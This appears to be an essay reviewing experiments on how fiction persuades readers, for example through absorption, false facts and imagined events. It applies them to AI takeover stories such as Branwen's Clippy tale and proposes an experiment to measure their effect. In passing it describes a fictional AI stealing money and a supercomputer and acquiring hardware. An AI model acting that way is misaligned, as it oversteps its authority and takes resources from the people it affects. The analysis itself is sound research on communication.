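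Green and Brock tested whether people who already thought the world was violent found the story more absorbing. They had measured the beliefs of 50 students five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs didn't predict absorption. In the fourth experiment, with 258 students and a different story, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and the students' beliefs then agreed less with the story. This is the best evidence that absorption itself affects beliefs. But most of these comparisons are between readers of the same story, so they don't show how much a story changed the average reader's beliefs.

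The second experiment, which had only 69 students, is the most relevant to Branwen's Clippy story. Highly absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the text. If that also applies to technical fiction, the people who enjoy the story most may be the least likely to notice a weak step in it.

### False facts that stay

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general-knowledge test. Readers gave answers they had picked up from the stories, including false ones, and did so more often if they had read the stories repeatedly. They knew they were using the stories, but they also became more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even false answers that people rarely come up with on their own.

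In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried to keep students from picking up errors from stories. Warning students that the stories contained errors didn't help, and neither did using easier stories, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. Students did better when they had to check every sentence. They still repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's 2013 summary of the study on the blog OnFiction.

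Such effects can grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) had 81 people read either a story containing true and false claims or an unrelated one. The false claims had a large effect on readers' beliefs immediately and a larger one in a group questioned two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after the story, but their certainty had returned to normal after two weeks. These results contradict standard theories of persuasion, which predict that a belief lasts only if people think carefully about the message, as readers of fiction seldom do.

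The usual explanation for this "sleeper effect" is that people at first discount a claim because it came from a story, then forget the source but remember the claim. The experiment was small, with about 20 people for each combination of text and delay if the groups were equal. Marsh and colleagues also found that after a week the effect was strongest for facts they had already tested people on once, so asking the questions may help fix the answers in memory.

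These experiments mostly used incidental facts, and coming to believe in an AI takeover is a much bigger change than getting a quiz question wrong. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory, but that some fiction still influences what they believe. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, fiction about conspiracies did not persuade its audience. People usually have some view about conspiracies already, which makes them a closer comparison to AI takeover than facts about toothbrushing.

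### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. The table puts the results of three meta-analyses on a common scale: *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016), *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), and *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*. The formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>) converts a correlation *r* into a difference *d* in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

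| Meta-analysis | Material | People | Reported effect | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Narratives in general | 7,376 | *r* = 0.17 on beliefs | 0.35 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Film, television and radio | 24,380 across all outcomes | 0.316 on beliefs | 0.32 |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Health stories | 9,330 | *r* = 0.063 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.13 |

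A shift of 0.32 standard deviations would move somebody from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile. That is a real change of opinion, but it would turn few sceptics into believers. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, sometimes of months or years. They also found larger effects in laboratory and online experiments than in everyday settings, so the figure may be too high for somebody reading at home.

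Both original stories are texts, and the health meta-analysis found no significant effect from printed stories, only from audio and video. Rahmani and colleagues left out print, so their results apply better to Frost's film than to Yudkowsky's story. But the experiments with the murder and the false facts used written stories, so print can have some effect.

For takeover fiction, the more important comparison is between a story and an argument for the same thing. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such tests. Stories did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any kind of outcome. The researchers suggest that stories' main advantage may be that more people, and different people, choose to watch or listen to them. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis aimed at health campaigns, links statistics with changes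 in beliefs and attitudes, and stories with changes in what people intend to do. If the same is true of AI, an essay might be better at convincing someone that a takeover is possible, and a story better at getting them to act.

### Imagining an election and an invasion

A story also makes readers imagine an event, and this alone can affect how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He gave them no new information about the candidates, but those who imagined Ford winning thought Ford more likely to win than the others did, and the same was true of Carter.

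Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) got a similar result from professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them.

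The forecasters probably struggled to think of a reason for a suspension until someone gave them one. Takeover stories give readers many reasons a takeover might happen. A reader who considers an AI takeover almost impossible may think it more probable after following Clippy from a web form to a stolen supercomputer, without learning anything new about real systems. Some of that increase may be justified if the reader had overlooked a possibility. The experiments show that probability estimates rise, but not how much of the rise is a mistake.

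### Texts about AI

Tabi Ward's honours project, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, comes closest to testing AI stories on the general public. Ward's team gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one giving statistics.

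Concern rose after every story, and rose more after stories about a single victim (*p* = 0.016). The difference was small (coefficient 0.06), and about 0.04 of it was mediated by readers' ratings of how vivid the story was. (The caption to a graph gives the opposite result for vividness, apparently by mistake.) Every participant read about an AI risk, so part of the general rise might have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants found the story about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling, although it was the only one set in the future rather than drawn from a news report.

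The team recommends examples that people can picture, such as AIs that earn money and rent more hardware. Branwen's Clippy does something similar with stolen money. A LessWrong reader replied to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* that overly specific scenarios can backfire. *The As-If Machine* (2026) partly supports this. It describes experiments in which people wrote about possible futures with an AI's help, to make distant policy risks feel closer to their own lives. A detail that had seemed plausible could stop fitting when the participant changed the story's direction. Focusing on one person's life also sometimes left institutions and the causes of the problem vague.

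The longest follow-up comes from a test of essays. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of four essays on AI risk or, as a placebo, an unrelated essay arguing that we may not live in a simulation. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the rise remained a month later. Readers also became slightly more inclined to think that a human-level AI could become superintelligent within a year, with the average rating rising from 4.8 to 5.2.

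The four essays didn't differ significantly in how much they changed readers' beliefs, despite their very different styles. One author said that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others and did only slightly worse, but its effect also shrank the most over the following month, which Alexander attributed to chance. A commenter suggested that readers were being polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander pointed out that half of them had given no rating beforehand, so they had no earlier number to raise. Even so, people who like an author may be readier to agree with him. More than a third of those who took the first survey did not take the second.

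Experts have proved harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each to read one of four short excerpts. These were a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; two warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy; and an ordinary magazine article about AI. Field asked how much the experts agreed with nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the scenario raised it no more than the magazine article did. Asked what was wrong with the excerpt they had read, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

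Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each excerpt. If Field had compared only the answers given afterwards, a test that size could reliably have detected only differences of about one point or more on his five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after made the test more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect as large as those in the meta-analyses.

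Few comparable studies exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), based on a survey at a Harvard book talk, notes that little research has examined how audiences' views on existential risk from AI change after they hear arguments. None of the experiments here compared a takeover story with an argument for the same conclusion.

### What they suggest about the two stories

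The Clippy story should be more absorbing than *That Alien Message*, at least by Green and Brock's measure. Four of their 15 questions are about how vividly readers picture particular characters or things in the story. Branwen's readers can picture the tired researcher, but Yudkowsky's humans have no names or faces. If *That Alien Message* persuades people, it is probably because they follow the reasoning or are surprised to learn who the AI is.

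Branwen's readers may also pick up technical claims without meaning to. A reader who knows nothing about cryptography could come away believing that some currencies use floating-point arithmetic in their proofs, and later forget that the idea came from a comic story. Branwen's reader mode might make this worse, because some beliefs may already have shifted by the time the links appear. But it could help if the links lead readers to go back and check the claims.

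Which details readers remember may depend on the plot. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* describes two opposing possibilities. Absorbed readers may overlook errors, but stories also encourage readers to connect events, which could weaken their memory of details outside the main plot. Such details can still be essential to a story's argument. MoogleBook's averaged graphs, for example, take up only a moment of the story, and the five-sentence summary on LessWrong left them out.

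Technically trained readers might react differently. Many already have firm views on AI risk, and they are more likely to notice mistakes, which could break their absorption. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, an experiment with 152 students, those who found a story more realistic were more absorbed in it. One wrong detail might spoil the Clippy story for a cryptographer, while a reader who recognizes the research behind the strange phrases might find it more realistic than other readers would.

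LessWrong's readers also see objections in the comments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reported how people responded to arguments about AI risk, and one reader remarked that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the direction of the change. A story may therefore affect readers differently when it appears with comments than when it appears alone.

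But expertise and a taste for argument protect such readers less than they might hope. The forecasters who rated the invasion of Poland made such estimates professionally. Green and Brock found almost no relation between how much people enjoy thinking and how absorbed they became in a story (*r* = 0.09), and Appel and Richter cite earlier studies in which stories also persuaded people who tend to think carefully. Readers on a forum may resist a story's main claim, which they expect to argue about, more than its passing remarks about subjects they don't know.

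### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would randomly assign people to read a takeover story, an essay making the same claims, both, or an unrelated story. The group reading both would spend twice as long on the subject, so a fifth group should read two essays. Half of the people reading both should get the story first, because a story may make the essay easier to follow, or an essay may make readers wary of the story.

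The essay needs to match the story closely. Yudkowsky's essay in the middle of *That Alien Message* would be a poor match because it leaves out the takeover. Several stories and several essays would be better than one of each. *The As-If Machine* compared its method with only one fixed text in each experiment, which makes it hard to tell how much the results depend on the method and how much on that text.

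Experimenters should ask readers separately whether a takeover is possible, how likely it is, how fast it might happen, and whether they support particular policies, such as a reporting rule for large training runs. "How worried are you about AI?" is too broad to be the only question. They should also test readers on technical claims from the texts, including some that the story gets wrong, to distinguish learning from mere persuasion. A month later, they should repeat the questions and ask readers where they learned each claim. They should save some questions for the second survey, in case answering them the first time helps readers remember.

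If stories and essays really differ by only 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting this would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> / 0.1<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,570

people in each group. With about as many dropping out as in Alexander's survey, five groups would have to start with roughly 12,000. Measuring opinions beforehand could halve that if people's earlier and later answers correlate at about 0.7. It would be best to do this some weeks in advance, as Green and Brock did, so that people have time to forget their first answers.

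Testing experts would require a separate and much less sensitive experiment. Field emailed 1,090 people and got replies from about 10%. At that rate, the experimenters would have to email nearly 16,000 experts to fill one group of 1,570.

It would be useful to test another version of the story in which the AI stays under control, with the same characters and amount of technical detail. If this version lowered readers' estimates as much as the takeover story raised them, readers would be following whichever plot they were given. If the takeover story had a much larger effect, something in its content would have to explain the difference, though that could be the fear it provokes as easily as good reasoning.

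Random assignment makes everyone read what they are given, so it can't measure the advantage that Rahmani and colleagues thought might matter most. Another group should therefore see only the titles and opening paragraphs of the story and the essay, choose one or neither to read, and be free to stop at any time.
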